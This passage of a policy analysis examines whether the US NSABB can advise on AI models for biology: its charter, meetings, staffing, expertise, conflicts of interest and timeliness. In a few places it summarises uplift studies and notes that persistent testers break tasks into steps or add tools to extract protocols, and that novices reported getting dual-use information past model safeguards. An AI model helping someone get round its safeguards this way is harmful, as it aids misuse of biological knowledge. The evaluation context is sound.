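The board has also shrunk. In the September copy, NIH names five voting members, including Haynes and Levinson, who is now the chair. Carter and Johnson are not among them, although working group members need not belong to the board. Three of the five would make a quorum, so if the charter is in force, the board could still lawfully vote on a draft. But it would have far fewer people to question the working group's conclusions than a full board of 25.

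We can't tell from this whether the members could have answered the charge well. They had two months before the change of administration and less than six before the executive order, and the board has published no draft to judge them by. The episode is better evidence of how much an assignment depends on the officials who give it. Once the 2024 policy was set to end, someone had to decide whether to rewrite the charge, narrow it to the tasks that did not need the policy, or withdraw it, and the members could not call a meeting to decide this themselves.

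## Who decides when the board meets and what it is asked

The NSABB can lawfully advise on many AI questions without being asked, but its members cannot call a meeting to discuss them. Federal officials hold nearly all the power to decide whether the board meets, which questions it takes up and who works on them.

A committee can have a wide scope, meaning that it may discuss many subjects, and independent members, who are free to reach their own conclusions, but still have little control over its agenda. On 28 February 2022, for example, NIH's acting director, Lawrence Tabak, presented the board with an expanded charge to review federal policies on dangerous pathogen research. According to the minutes (NSABB, 2022), Mark Denison of Vanderbilt University replied that one of those policies was inadequate because it made exceptions for vaccines and surveillance but did not address antiviral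 drugs. Denison could criticise the policy in front of the officials responsible for it, but those officials had chosen the subject and date of the meeting.

The federal rules on advisory committees protect members' independence of judgement more than their say over the agenda. The current rules, reproduced in eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), require an agency to have procedures to keep the official who appoints the members, or any special interest, from inappropriately influencing a committee's advice. Neither these rules nor the board's statute gives board members a right to choose the questions they are asked.

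### The powers of the Secretary and the NIH officer

The Secretary of Health and Human Services appoints the voting members and names the chair. Congress set no minimum number of members, so a Secretary can shrink the board by leaving seats empty. The board had 16 voting members at the February 2022 meeting. The five members NIH listed in September 2026 were all among those 16, so if the list is current, nobody who joined after that meeting is still on the board. Unless the Secretary has reappointed them, all five have served longer than the four-year maximum term. The charter lets them stay until a successor arrives, so the Secretary could replace any of them by naming a successor.

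The Secretary could probably dismiss them sooner. Under the federal rules, committee members serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them unless a statute or similar authority provides otherwise, and the NSABB's statute has no provision on removal. According to FASEB (2026), a federation of biological research societies, members of other science boards have recently lost their seats this way, including the entire National Science Board on 24 April 2026.

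The designated federal officer, whom the NIH director assigns, controls the board's meetings. FACA, a federal statute, requires this officer to attend every meeting and lets the officer adjourn one when adjourning is, in the officer's judgment, in the public interest. It also requires the officer to call each meeting or approve it in advance, and HHS could not remove that rule by rewriting the board's charter. But the words "advance approval" leave room for members to propose a meeting, and nothing in FACA prevents HHS from telling the officer to approve such proposals routinely.

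The officer also creates the working groups, so members who wanted to study a new kind of AI model could not form a group on their own authority. Congress lets the advisory councils of NIH's individual institutes appoint subcommittees and convene workshops and conferences (*42 USC 284a*), but the NSABB's statute contains no similar power.

### Staff and money

A board that meets a few times a year depends on staff to find experts, gather evidence and prepare drafts. FACA makes the host agency responsible for this support, and only one agency can be responsible at a time, even if the committee reports to several. FACA also calls for any law that creates a committee to include provisions ensuring adequate staff and funds. The NSABB's statute has none, so the amount of support is largely up to HHS and NIH.

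HHS publishes estimates in each charter. The operating costs below include members' pay and travel but exclude staff.

| Charter | Staff support, in person-years | Cost of staff | Other operating costs | Full meetings expected each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 4.0 | $388,334 | $152,798 | About 2 |
| 2016 | 1.5 | $156,637 | $274,900 | About 2 |
| 2024 | 0.2 | $43,539 | $147,127 | About 3 |

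HHS's estimate of staff time fell by 95 per cent between the 2012 and 2024 charters, while the expected number of meetings rose. Operating costs were almost the same in both. The 2024 staffing figure works out at about $218,000 for a full year of staff time, more than twice the 2012 rate, which suggests that it covers a small part of a senior employee's time.

At about one day a week, the staff would have roughly 17 days for each of three meetings a year. In that time they would have to handle public notices, minutes, members' training and the website, as well as any research for the working groups. NIH probably could not have supported all seven tasks in the AI charge with so little staff time.

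The figure is only an estimate, however, and NIH could assign more people. HHS approved it seven months before NIH presented the charge, so it may reflect a quiet year rather than a decision about AI. But the members have no budget of their own, so they could not hire a machine-learning specialist themselves and would have to ask the agency for help.

### When the charter expires

If HHS did not renew the charter that ran out in April 2026, the board is not allowed to do anything except prepare and file a new one. Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain that the General Services Administration (GSA) treats a statutory committee with no end date and no approved charter as "administratively inactive". In that case, the board could not vote on advice about AI, even if its working group had finished a draft.

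The board itself would still exist in law. FACA normally ends a committee after two years unless the law provides for a different duration, and the board's statute does not state one. Under the federal rules, however, a statute can also set a duration by implication. Congress ordered the Secretary to establish the board and gave the board continuing duties, which very likely implies that it continues until Congress decides otherwise. The 2024 charter fits this reading, since it describes the board's duration as "continuing" and applies the two-year limit only to the charter. In the 2016 charter, however, HHS wrote that the board itself would terminate after two years unless renewed.

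A President cannot abolish a statutory committee by executive order, as Stuessy and Marchsteiner point out, but officials can achieve much the same result by not filing a charter. Under FACA's section on charters, the only consequence of a missed filing is that the committee must stop work, so the section puts pressure only on officials who want the committee's advice.

It is unclear whether HHS renewed the charter in 2026. NIH's page shows the old charter, but the page may be out of date. The lack of a public announcement would not show that the charter lapsed, either. NIH published a *Notice of Charter Renewal* in 2018, but the current rules require a Federal Register notice only for committees that an agency keeps by choice, and the NSABB has not been one since 2022.

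HHS would still have to send a new charter to committees of Congress, the Library of Congress and GSA, among others. Charters for all federal advisory committees go into GSA's public database, according to GSA's *Federal Advisory Committee Charters*, so a renewed charter should be there even if NIH has not updated its own page.

### NIH as funder and host

The board reviews the oversight of research that NIH funds. NIH also supplies the officer who controls the board's meetings, and the NIH director is one of the officials the board advises. Congress is partly responsible for this arrangement, because the board's statute requires the Secretary to establish the board "acting through the Director of NIH".

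The objection to NIH's dual role is that NIH sponsors research and also influences when an outside committee examines the oversight of that research. A critical review could lead to restrictions on NIH's grants or embarrass the people who approved them. Even officials acting in good faith, with limited staff time, could easily keep putting off a review of their own decisions in favour of something that seemed more urgent.

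The 2022 assignment only partly supports this objection. NIH officials presented the charge and set a goal of finishing by the end of the year. Jessica Tucker, the designated federal officer, was acting deputy director of the NIH office that supports the board. Yet the board reviewed, among other policies, the framework that HHS, NIH's parent department, used to decide whether to fund experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. The White House had also requested part of the work. NIH's position therefore did not keep its department's policy from being reviewed, although the government still decided when the review would happen.

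At the same meeting, several members asked what the charge covered. Pamela Silver of Harvard University asked whether the board would review how dual-use grants had been approved. Gerald Parker, the board's chair, replied that it would assess policies and did not need to "drill down to the level of individual grants". Karmella Haynes asked about rebuilding public trust in scientists, and Jacqueline Fletcher of Oklahoma State University asked about threats to agriculture. Parker interpreted the charge broadly on both points.

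The NSABB minutes record no objection to the government setting the terms. This is only weak evidence that the members were content with them, because the meeting lasted just 67 minutes and the minutes are a summary. The exchange with Silver shows that a member who suspected NIH had wrongly approved a particular grant would have had to raise it outside the review.

In July 2024 a Senate committee held a hearing on a bill to create a separate Life Sciences Research Security Board, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024).

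For AI, the strength of the objection depends on who paid for the model. If a university built a virus model with an NIH grant, NIH would have to decide whether to let the board examine work that NIH itself had funded. If a company built the model with private money, NIH would have no grant to defend. It might still decline to call a meeting, but more likely because it lacked staff or thought another agency should handle the subject.

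### Should officials choose the questions?

A committee's advice is most useful when an official has asked for it, because that official usually has a decision to make and can tell the members which options are realistic and when the answer is due. If the members chose a subject themselves, they could spend a year on a report that no agency had the authority or money to act on. With so little staff time, that report could also displace one that an agency needed.

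Supporters of government control can also argue that it is more accountable. Voters can punish an administration for a bad policy, but they can't vote out a part-time adviser. Board members also keep their outside jobs, and one who worked for an AI company might push for an inquiry into a competitor's model. When Congress wrote FACA in 1972, a Senate committee warned that advisory committees working out of public view might exert "subjective influence not in the public interest" on federal decisions.

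These concerns justify rules about conflicts of interest and final decisions, but they do not require officials to have a veto over every question. If the board decided to study a model and then recommended a new grant condition, NIH could still reject the recommendation. NIH might even become more accountable, because it would have to respond to public advice or be seen to ignore it. The board's existing rules already require the member with the competitor to step aside.

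The argument about usefulness is stronger, but it assumes that officials know what to ask. That was a fair assumption in 2022, when the government wanted a review of policies it had run for years. It is less safe for AI models, because a board member who works with a new tool may notice a problem before any agency has heard of the tool. Self-initiated work therefore makes most sense for short warnings about something new. A full policy review takes much more staff time, so there is a better case for waiting until an agency intends to use the review.

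### A model that no agency has asked about

Suppose a university laboratory with an NIH grant releases a publicly downloadable model that predicts which genetic changes would help a respiratory virus escape immunity. Three of the board's five members read the accompanying paper and conclude that the laboratory did too little testing before the release, but no agency has asked the board about the model.

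The subject is within the board's scope because the model is federally funded biomedical research. But if the charter has lapsed, the members cannot act as a board until HHS files a new one. They cannot file it themselves because federal rules assign that to the department's committee management officer or another official the department chooses.

If the charter is in force, they can ask the designated federal officer for a meeting. They could reasonably argue that the model falls under the 2024 charge, if NIH still treats that charge as open. If the officer agrees, the board can discuss the model in public and vote on advice to NIH.

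If the officer refuses, neither FACA nor the charter provides an appeal. The members could take their request to the NIH director or the Secretary, but the director assigned the officer and the Secretary can remove the members. Suing under the federal rules would not help, because those rules create no right that a committee or its members can enforce against the government.

The three members could do some preparation without a public meeting. The rules in the eCFR exempt gatherings at which members only collect information, do research or analyse facts before a public deliberation. They could interview the model's developers and compare its predictions with published laboratory results, but they could not debate what the board should recommend. The exemption also covers only preparation for a public deliberation, so the members would have a weak claim to it if the officer has already refused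 one.

A scientist outside the board could send it a written warning at any time. Under FACA, the public can generally inspect the documents that a committee receives, so anyone who asked could normally see the warning. But the officer would have no duty to put it on an agenda.

The three members have much more freedom as individuals. FACA does not cover a conversation between an official and one expert, or a roundtable at which officials want individual opinions rather than a consensus. Each member could call OSTP, write to NIH or publish an article about the model. They would still have to follow the conduct rules for special government employees, and should make clear that they were not speaking for the board. A joint letter would need particular care, because three signatures would represent a majority of the board and readers could easily mistake the letter for official advice. A Secretary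 who disliked the letter could also dismiss its signers.

An individual warning might reach the right official within a day, faster than any board meeting. But the other members would not have questioned it or discussed it in public, and the three could be wrong about the model. Its predictions might fail in the laboratory, or the developers might have left some tests out of the paper. If the officer refused a meeting, the members could still raise the alarm on their own, but the board could not check whether it was justified.

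The officer might have a good reason to refuse a meeting, such as a concern that a public meeting would draw attention to a dangerous model. FACA requires the head of the agency to give written reasons for closing a meeting to the public, but it does not require any explanation for declining to hold a meeting. NIH could therefore turn down a request to examine a model it had paid for without telling the public why.

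## Whether the members can judge machine-learning questions

If NIH called a meeting about an AI model for biology, the members would have to decide whether its developers had tested it properly, which takes knowledge of machine learning as well as biology. Judging by their jobs, none of the board's five listed members specialises in machine learning, and neither did anyone on the 2016 or 2022 rosters.

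### The charter's list and three rosters

The 2024 charter calls for members with expertise in biology, infectious diseases, public health, ethics and national security, and lists 21 further fields. These include virology, epidemiology, plant health, food production, radiation safety and export controls, but not computer science, machine learning or statistics. The omission was more understandable in 2008, when NIH listed much the same fields on its website.

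The Secretary is not limited to the list, because the charter allows any other field the Secretary finds appropriate. One of the 21 listed fields, "Industry Perspective", could already cover someone from an AI company. The gap therefore comes from who has been appointed, and the Secretary could fill it without amending the charter.

In 2016 the board had 22 voting members, according to its published roster. Most worked in microbiology, infectious disease or public health. The exceptions included Susan Wolf, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford. Jason Boehm of NIST sat ex officio for the Department of Commerce, so the board then had a direct link to the agency that now houses CAISI.

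The board's 16 members in February 2022 had somewhat more varied backgrounds. They included a retired Merck vaccine executive, a former White House biodefence adviser, Harvard's chief research compliance officer and the ethicist Alex John London. London's later work on publishing computational biology probably makes him the closest the board has had to a specialist in the subject of its AI charge, but he is not on the current list.

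The five who remain are:

- Rachel Levinson, the chair, a science-policy specialist at Arizona State University who was once OSTP's assistant director for life sciences
- Shannon Benjamin, who manages environmental health and safety at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company
- Karmella Haynes, a biomedical engineer at Georgia Tech and Emory University
- Syra Madad, who runs the special pathogens programme for New York City's public hospitals
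- Dennis Metzger, an emeritus professor of immunology and microbial disease at Albany Medical College

This is a reasonable group to ask about laboratory safety or hospital preparedness. But 20 of the 25 seats are empty, and the board now relies largely on Metzger for expertise in virus research, which was once one of its strengths. NIH does not appear to have published any appointments since the September 2026 list.

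### What the charge asks members to know

The 2024 charge asked for tests of what AI models can do, and the results depend partly on the tester's persistence. A tester who asks once in plain language may conclude that a model is harmless, while a more persistent one breaks the task into steps, gives the model a search tool and gets a usable protocol. A machine-learning researcher is most likely to notice that a developer has tried only the first approach. The tests also need a biologist to write the questions and mark the answers, and a statistician to determine how many questions are enough.

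The charge also covers datasets. A developer can leave the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses out of a model's training data, hoping to make the model bad at designing those viruses. A virologist can say which sequences to remove. But the model might infer the missing sequences from those of related viruses, or a user might download the model and train it further on the omitted sequences. A board of biologists could therefore approve a filter that removes the right sequences but doesn't prevent the model from being used to design dangerous viruses.

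Assessing access controls, such as customer checks and software that blocks certain requests, requires someone who knows how people get around them. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices computer-based biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. These are self-reports, and dual-use information is not necessarily dangerous, but the finding is a good reason to test a company's safeguards rather than rely on its description of them.

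The members would also need to forecast, because by the time an agency acts on their advice, developers will have released new models. Specialists find this hard too. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial and a survey held alongside it. Subject experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, expected 12 per cent of novices to complete the trial's main tasks with the internet alone, and 27 per cent with language models as well. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent.

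According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, survey respondents also thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift in the laboratory. Their forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's answers. Agreement doesn't make a forecast correct, but the board could use the same method without a forecaster among its members.

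### The laboratory trial

The trial is a good test of whether the board could interpret evidence about AI, because it appears to be the best evidence on uplift in a real laboratory and is easy to misread. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. But nobody knew whether a beginner with such a model could do the physical work, and the trial was run to find out.

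Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, with safety training but no scientific instruction. The five tasks together modelled the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

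Only nine people did so, four with language models and five without. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the model users succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model users reached the step. Pooling the results of all five tasks, the researchers estimated that access to a language model made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

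Suppose NIH asked the board whether these results justified fewer safeguards on chatbots that funded laboratories use. A biologist would want to know how closely the tasks resembled a real attempt to make a pathogen. The participants worked with a harmless virus in a stocked laboratory. The researchers simplified the DNA assembly and set the tasks separately, so nobody had to complete a whole project. A real novice would face obstacles that the trial left out, and it is unclear whether a language model would help with them. The biologist would also ask about people with some training. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may benefit more from these models because they can recognise a wrong answer.

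A statistician would start with the nine successes. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Failing to find a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that there was none. The pooled estimate makes better use of the data, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, and its interval runs from a loss of about a quarter to a gain of more than two and a half times. They put the probability of some benefit at 85.5 per cent. The statistician would also be wary of the cell culture result, because it is significant only among participants who attended nearly every session, and the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance of a false positive.

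The same statistician could tell NIH what a better trial would require. A trial planned with the researchers' own method would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. That is more than four times the size of the original trial. A cheaper option would be to use progress through the intermediate steps as the main measure.

The machine-learning researcher would first ask which models the participants used. They were the leading models of mid-2025, which their developers have since replaced. The researcher would then ask how well people used them. Participants had four hours of training, and 40 per cent of those with language models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing cell culture may be the quickest way to ask what is wrong with it. More skilled users might have got more help, though within the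 trial heavier use did not predict success at cell culture. The researcher would also notice that the models ran without their safety classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests and answers. The trial therefore measured what the models could contribute without these classifiers and cannot show whether the classifiers work.

The DNA assembly task would probably interest this researcher most. The models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues point out that newer systems built for biology make far fewer errors in sequence analysis. If sequence errors held participants back, repeating the trial with such systems could produce a quite different result.

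Hearing from only one of these experts could mislead the board. The biologist might find the low success rates reassuring, the statistician might call the trial inconclusive and stop there, and the machine-learning researcher might dismiss it as out of date. Together, their questions support fairly specific advice. The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models give novices a very large benefit on average, but it does not justify removing safeguards from newer models. NIH should fund a repeat, and DNA assembly is the task to monitor most closely.

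The board would also have to reconcile the trial with the study by Zhang and colleagues, in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The two results are compatible because answering a question about a procedure is easier than carrying it out. But a member who had read only one of the studies could give NIH confident advice in either direction, depending on which one.

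### Borrowing the missing expertise

A board with no machine-learning member can still do at least some of this work, because it doesn't have to rely on its own members for everything. Levinson seems to have planned on outside help from the start. When HHS named her chair in January 2025, she said she looked forward to "being informed by experts in AI", according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Department of Health and Human Services Names Rachel Levinson as Chair* (2025).

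Consultants are the simplest way to get that help. For its study of AI and biology, a National Academies committee co-chaired by the head of a protein design institute heard from Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. The NSABB's working groups can also bring in such experts, though without a vote.

Outside members of a working group have more power because the charter lets every subcommittee member vote on its actions, whether or not they sit on the board. Three members make a quorum. A machine-learning researcher could therefore help write the board's draft advice on the trial and vote against a version that misinterpreted it. NIH has already brought in Sarah Carter, the working group's co-chair, this way for biosecurity policy. Hong and colleagues list a Sarah Carter, apparently the same person, on the advisory board they consulted about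 the trial's design and the risks of publishing it, so the working group may have had a member who knew the trial before it was published.

Federal staff, including the board's ex officio member from the Department of Energy, are a third source of help. CAISI's staff would be more useful on model testing, but they would need an invitation because the Department of Commerce has no seat on the board. NIH's staff could find and brief outside experts, although they have little time for the board.

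With this kind of help, the board could probably produce a sound report on a well-defined question, such as how to read the trial. It would have more trouble when the experts disagreed. Suppose one consultant tells the members that a developer's data filter works, and another says that anyone could undo it in an afternoon. Both may sound convincing, and the five members would have to choose between them without being able to check their technical claims. The members could ask the consultants to state jointly where they differ and what test would settle it, but someone would still have to judge whether the test was fair.

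Being present for the whole discussion matters more than having a vote, since a single machine-learning member could not outvote four colleagues. Members may change a working group's draft when the full board discusses it. If they rewrote "no significant difference was found" as "language models do not help novices", a statistician who was present would object at once, while a consultant who had left might see the change only after publication. A permanent member could also propose questions that nobody had thought to ask a consultant.

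### Experts who work for AI developers

Many of the people who know most about these systems work for the companies that build them. Hong and colleagues, for example, thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with the design and operations of their trial, whose funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They declare no competing interests and write that the funders had no authority over the design. Still, if NIH wanted a member with first-hand knowledge of the trial, many of the candidates would have some connection with a developer.

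Federal conflict-of-interest law does not exclude such people from the board. But members must withdraw from a discussion if they have a conflict, and an NIH official reminded them in 2022 that even the appearance of one is enough. The board then loses their knowledge as well as their vote.

Under an exception in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014), members of advisory committees may work on a matter of general application that affects their employer, as long as it affects the employer only as one of a class. In the regulation's own example, a chemist at a drug company may help write standards for AIDS vaccine trials even though the company is developing an AIDS vaccine. By the same reasoning, an employee of an AI company could help the board write guidance for every developer of biological models, but could not help judge whether the company's own model had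 passed a safety test.

The exception is less certain to apply when the class is very small. In another example from the regulation, a university employee on leave to work for the government may not help design a grant programme, even one open to every university, if their own university is one of only two or three likely to win a grant. Only a few companies build the most capable language models, so guidance written for them alone might affect each one distinctly enough to bar its employees from working on it. The board would most want those employees' help with that guidance.

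Stock in a member's employer is a more common obstacle. The exception covers the member's job but not the stock, and AI companies often pay staff partly in shares or options. A separate exemption for small holdings applies to publicly traded stock, so it would not help someone with shares in a private company. The agency can grant a waiver if it decides the interest is too small to affect the member's integrity. That would be hard to conclude about shares that make up much of a person's wealth.

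HHS already appoints people from industry to another of its committees, the National Biodefense Science Board. ASPR reserves four of that board's 13 voting seats for the pharmaceutical, biotechnology and device industries, and requires financial disclosures for ethics clearance. The NSABB can have a company employee as a member too, as Benjamin's post at Ginkgo shows.

Appointing university researchers would not necessarily avoid conflicts of interest, because many of them also advise companies. HHS's *Ethics Training for Special Government Employees* explains that the exception requires a real employment relationship and does not cover independent contractors, including some consultants. A professor who does paid consulting for an AI developer could therefore have to withdraw from a discussion of general guidance, while an employee of that developer who held no shares could take part.

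## Whether the board's advice arrives in time

At the board's first meeting, in June 2005, the White House official Rajeev Venkayya told members to anticipate concerns that might appear on newspaper front pages and to have answers ready before the questions arose, according to NSABB's *Summary of Inaugural Meeting* (2005). The board has seldom managed this. Its main policy studies have taken 13 to 22 months, and the government has then taken from eight months to five years to act, during which time AI models can change a great deal.

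### The meeting record

NIH lists 28 board meetings between 30 June 2005 and 21 November 2024, or about 1.4 a year, but the list is incomplete. An archived NSABB list that ends in March 2012 includes three closed sessions missing from NIH's: a review of confidential information on 29 September 2005, a national security briefing on 31 January 2007, and a meeting on 29–30 March 2012 about two bird flu papers. The board evidently counted the September 2005 session as a full meeting, because the NSABB (2005) minutes describe that November's meeting as its third. Adding all three raises the total to 31 and the rate to 1.6 a year. NIH's list could also be missing closed sessions held after March 2012.

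The board has met less often than planned. In 2005 it expected to meet every quarter, and HHS's later charters allowed for two or three meetings a year. In 2008 the board's website listed four sets of dates for 2009, apparently for planned meetings. The board met three times in 2009, but not on any of those dates.

The board began meeting less often early in its history. Counting closed sessions, it met 13 times by the end of 2009, or nearly three times a year, but only 18 times in the next 15 years. Since November 2012, it has had five gaps of more than 20 months between meetings.

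| Last meeting before the gap | Next meeting | Length of gap |
|---|---|---|
| 27 November 2012 | 22 October 2014 | 23 months |
| 11 May 2017 | 23 January 2020 | 32 months |
| 23 January 2020 | 28 February 2022 | 25 months |
| 27 January 2023 | 21 November 2024 | 22 months |
| 21 November 2024 | None listed by September 2026 | 21 months so far |

Together these gaps make up about three-quarters of the period since November 2012. During one of them, the board paused its work because members were needed for COVID-19 research and response, as the chair explained at the February 2022 meeting, according to the NSABB minutes. Three of the other gaps ended when the government had a new assignment for the board. The October 2014 meeting, for instance, took place six days after the White House announced a review of gain-of-function research.

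Meeting only when there is an assignment makes sense for reviewing an established policy, but it is a poor way to follow a changing technology because the members have no regular chance to compare what they have noticed.

The number of meetings does understate the board's work, since its working groups do most of their drafting between meetings. For example, on 10 December 2008 NIH presented the board with a charge to advise on how laboratories should vet people who handle dangerous pathogens. The board finalised its report by teleconference on 27 May 2009, less than six months later. The working group must have started somewhat before 10 December, because it presented preliminary findings that day. Even so, the board finished a report quickly when it had a specific question and met twice within a month to settle the text.

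### The board's delay and the government's

The time from a charge to a federal policy includes the board's study and the government's response. The table shows these two periods separately for the board's main assignments. The response period ends with the first federal policy or draft guidance to follow each report.

| Subject | Charge | Board's advice | Federal policy | Board's time | Government's time |
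|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of dual-use research | June 2005 | April 2007 (draft framework) | March 2012 | 22 months | 59 months |
| Synthesis of listed pathogens | June 2005 | October 2006 | By December 2009 (draft guidance for DNA suppliers) | 16 months | About 37 months |
| Two bird flu papers | Autumn 2011 | December 2011, revised March 2012 | No new policy; NIH statement in April 2012 | Under 3 months | 3 weeks after the revised advice |
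| Gain-of-function research | October 2014 | May 2016 | January 2017 | 19 months | 8 months |
| Review of the dual-use and pandemic-pathogen policies | February 2022 (expanded from January 2020) | March 2023 | May 2024 | 13 months | 14 months |
| *In silico* research and AI models | November 2024 | None by September 2026 | None in response | At least 21 months | Not applicable |

Excluding the bird flu papers and the unfinished AI assignment, the government took longer than the board in three cases out of four. The difference was largest for the original dual-use framework. In July 2006 the board approved criteria for identifying dual-use research, principles for communicating it, and recommendations for codes of conduct. It had also just formed a group to combine this work into an oversight system, and that group presented its draft on 19 April 2007 (NSABB 2007 minutes).

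The government held a public consultation on the framework in July 2008, and an NIH official was still giving the board a "status update" in October 2010. ASPR dates the resulting policy to 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second review of the bird flu papers, which described how to make the virus spread through the air between ferrets. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) attributed the new policy partly to "the urgency of the recent deliberations" over those papers. The government could evidently move faster once the subject became urgent, so the earlier delay was probably due more to priorities than to the difficulty of writing a policy.

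The gain-of-function review is the one case in which the board was clearly slower than the government. The board spent some of the review's 19 months waiting for evidence from a consultancy that NIH had hired to compare the dangers and benefits of the experiments, published as Gryphon Scientific's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016). The White House had paused funding for selected experiments in October 2014, before the board began, which stopped some scientists' work but made the wait less risky. NIH's 2024 charge came with no equivalent pause on AI models, so developers could continue to release them while the board studied how to reduce the risks.

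The 2022 review came closest to its timetable. NIH wanted the work finished by the end of that year, and the report came out about three months later. But the board took 38 months, including the pandemic gap, if counted from the narrower charge NIH gave it in January 2020. The government then took 14 months to issue its policy, which the President ordered replaced before it was due to take effect.

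The government can also ask for advice late. It did not ask the board to evaluate the federal dual-use policies until January 2020, almost eight years after issuing the first of them. It turned to the National Academies for advice on AI before it turned to the board. Shankar Sundaram, a National Security Council official, presented the sponsor's view of a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity on 21 June 2024, according to the National Academies' *Public Meeting Agendas* (2025). Five months later he gave opening remarks at the meeting where the NSABB received its AI charge.

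The delay in the AI assignment is harder to divide between the working group and NIH. The working group has had 21 months, longer than the board needed for three of its four completed policy studies. But NIH has not called a meeting at which the board could adopt a draft, so outsiders can't tell whether the working group is slow or has finished a draft that the board has had no chance to adopt.

### How much AI changes during a study

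One way to measure AI's pace is to track the length of the tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated that this length doubles every 4.2 months when models must succeed 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months.

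The board's 2022 review took 13 months. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, it would grow by a factor of about 9.5 during a study that long. A doubling time of 4.2 months gives a factor of about 8.5, so a ninefold change is a fair summary. But METR's longer-run estimate of about seven months, for 2019 to 2025, would give a factor of only 3.6.

Including the government's response, the process took 26 months, from the charge in February 2022 to the policy in May 2024. That is 6.5 doublings at the faster rate, or a factor of about 90. A policy that relied on tests from the start of a study could therefore be badly out of date by the time it appeared. The factor of 90 is too uncertain to use as a forecast, particularly because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

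These measurements come from software and similar tasks, not from biology, and a ninefold increase in task length does not make a model nine times as useful for making a virus. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues showed that a model that answers virology questions well does not necessarily help novices succeed in the lab. Cells still take days to grow, and a person still has to notice when they are contaminated.

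The board looks much less outpaced when its timelines are compared with how quickly biotechnologies spread. In a 2019 analysis, researchers at Gryphon Scientific estimated that new biotechnologies become accessible to many people with fairly little skill or money less than 4.5 years after discovery. They suggested that this could fall below 3.5 years by the end of the following decade. A 13-month study would take up about a quarter to a third of that time, and a 26-month process about half to three-fifths. The analysis predates the AI models in NIH's charge, however, so it may overstate how much time the board has.

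A downloadable design tool falls between these two measures. Its developer can improve it as quickly as other software, but users still need a laboratory to find out whether its designs work. The board would therefore need to revise its advice on releasing such a tool more often than its advice on handling a physical virus.

HHS estimated in 2024 that the board would meet three times a year, which is about once per doubling on the faster software measure. At its historical rate of 1.4 meetings a year, the board would meet about once every two doublings. The current gap between meetings has already lasted more than five doublings.

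### Which advice goes out of date

Some of the board's advice has lasted for years, so these figures are less damning than they would be if all its advice had to keep pace with the latest model. The board's 2007 framework defined dual-use research of concern as work that, "based on current understanding", could reasonably be expected to yield something that others could directly misapply to cause harm. The government's 2012 definition, quoted in ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, used nearly the same wording, but added "information" to the list of things someone could misapply and required the threat to be "significant". The 2012 policy was not fully superseded until July 2026, about 19 years after the board drafted its definition.

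The specific limits in the 2012 policy aged less well. The policy applied to 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment. By 2022 the government was asking the board whether that list was adequate for future threats. When HHS announced the July 2026 policy, it emphasised that the new policy focused on the possible consequences of research rather than a limited list of pathogens, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

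But advice can also last because it is too vague to be wrong. Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers in October 2024 to discuss the policy that followed the board's 2023 report. Participants supported the policy's aims but complained about undefined terms and a lack of practical guidance. One group worried that two universities could read the same rules quite differently. They wanted precise definitions and worked examples, which are the parts of a policy most likely to need revision.

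For AI, a useful answer would need both kinds of advice. One example is the publicly downloadable tool that predicts how a virus might escape antibodies. The board could advise developers to find out, before releasing such a tool, whether it predicts dangerous mutations better than anything already available. That principle would hold for years. Developers would also need to know which tools to compare it with, what test to use and how large an improvement should worry them. If the board fixed those details in a report and then did not meet for two years, developers would be left comparing new tools with obsolete ones.

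Advice based on a fixed pass mark is especially likely to go out of date. Suppose the board had recommended in November 2024 that a chatbot need extra safeguards once it matched virology experts on a troubleshooting test. OpenAI's o3 had passed that mark by early 2025, well before a 13-month study would have ended. The concern would still have been real, but the mark could no longer have distinguished among the leading models.

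### When the board has been quick

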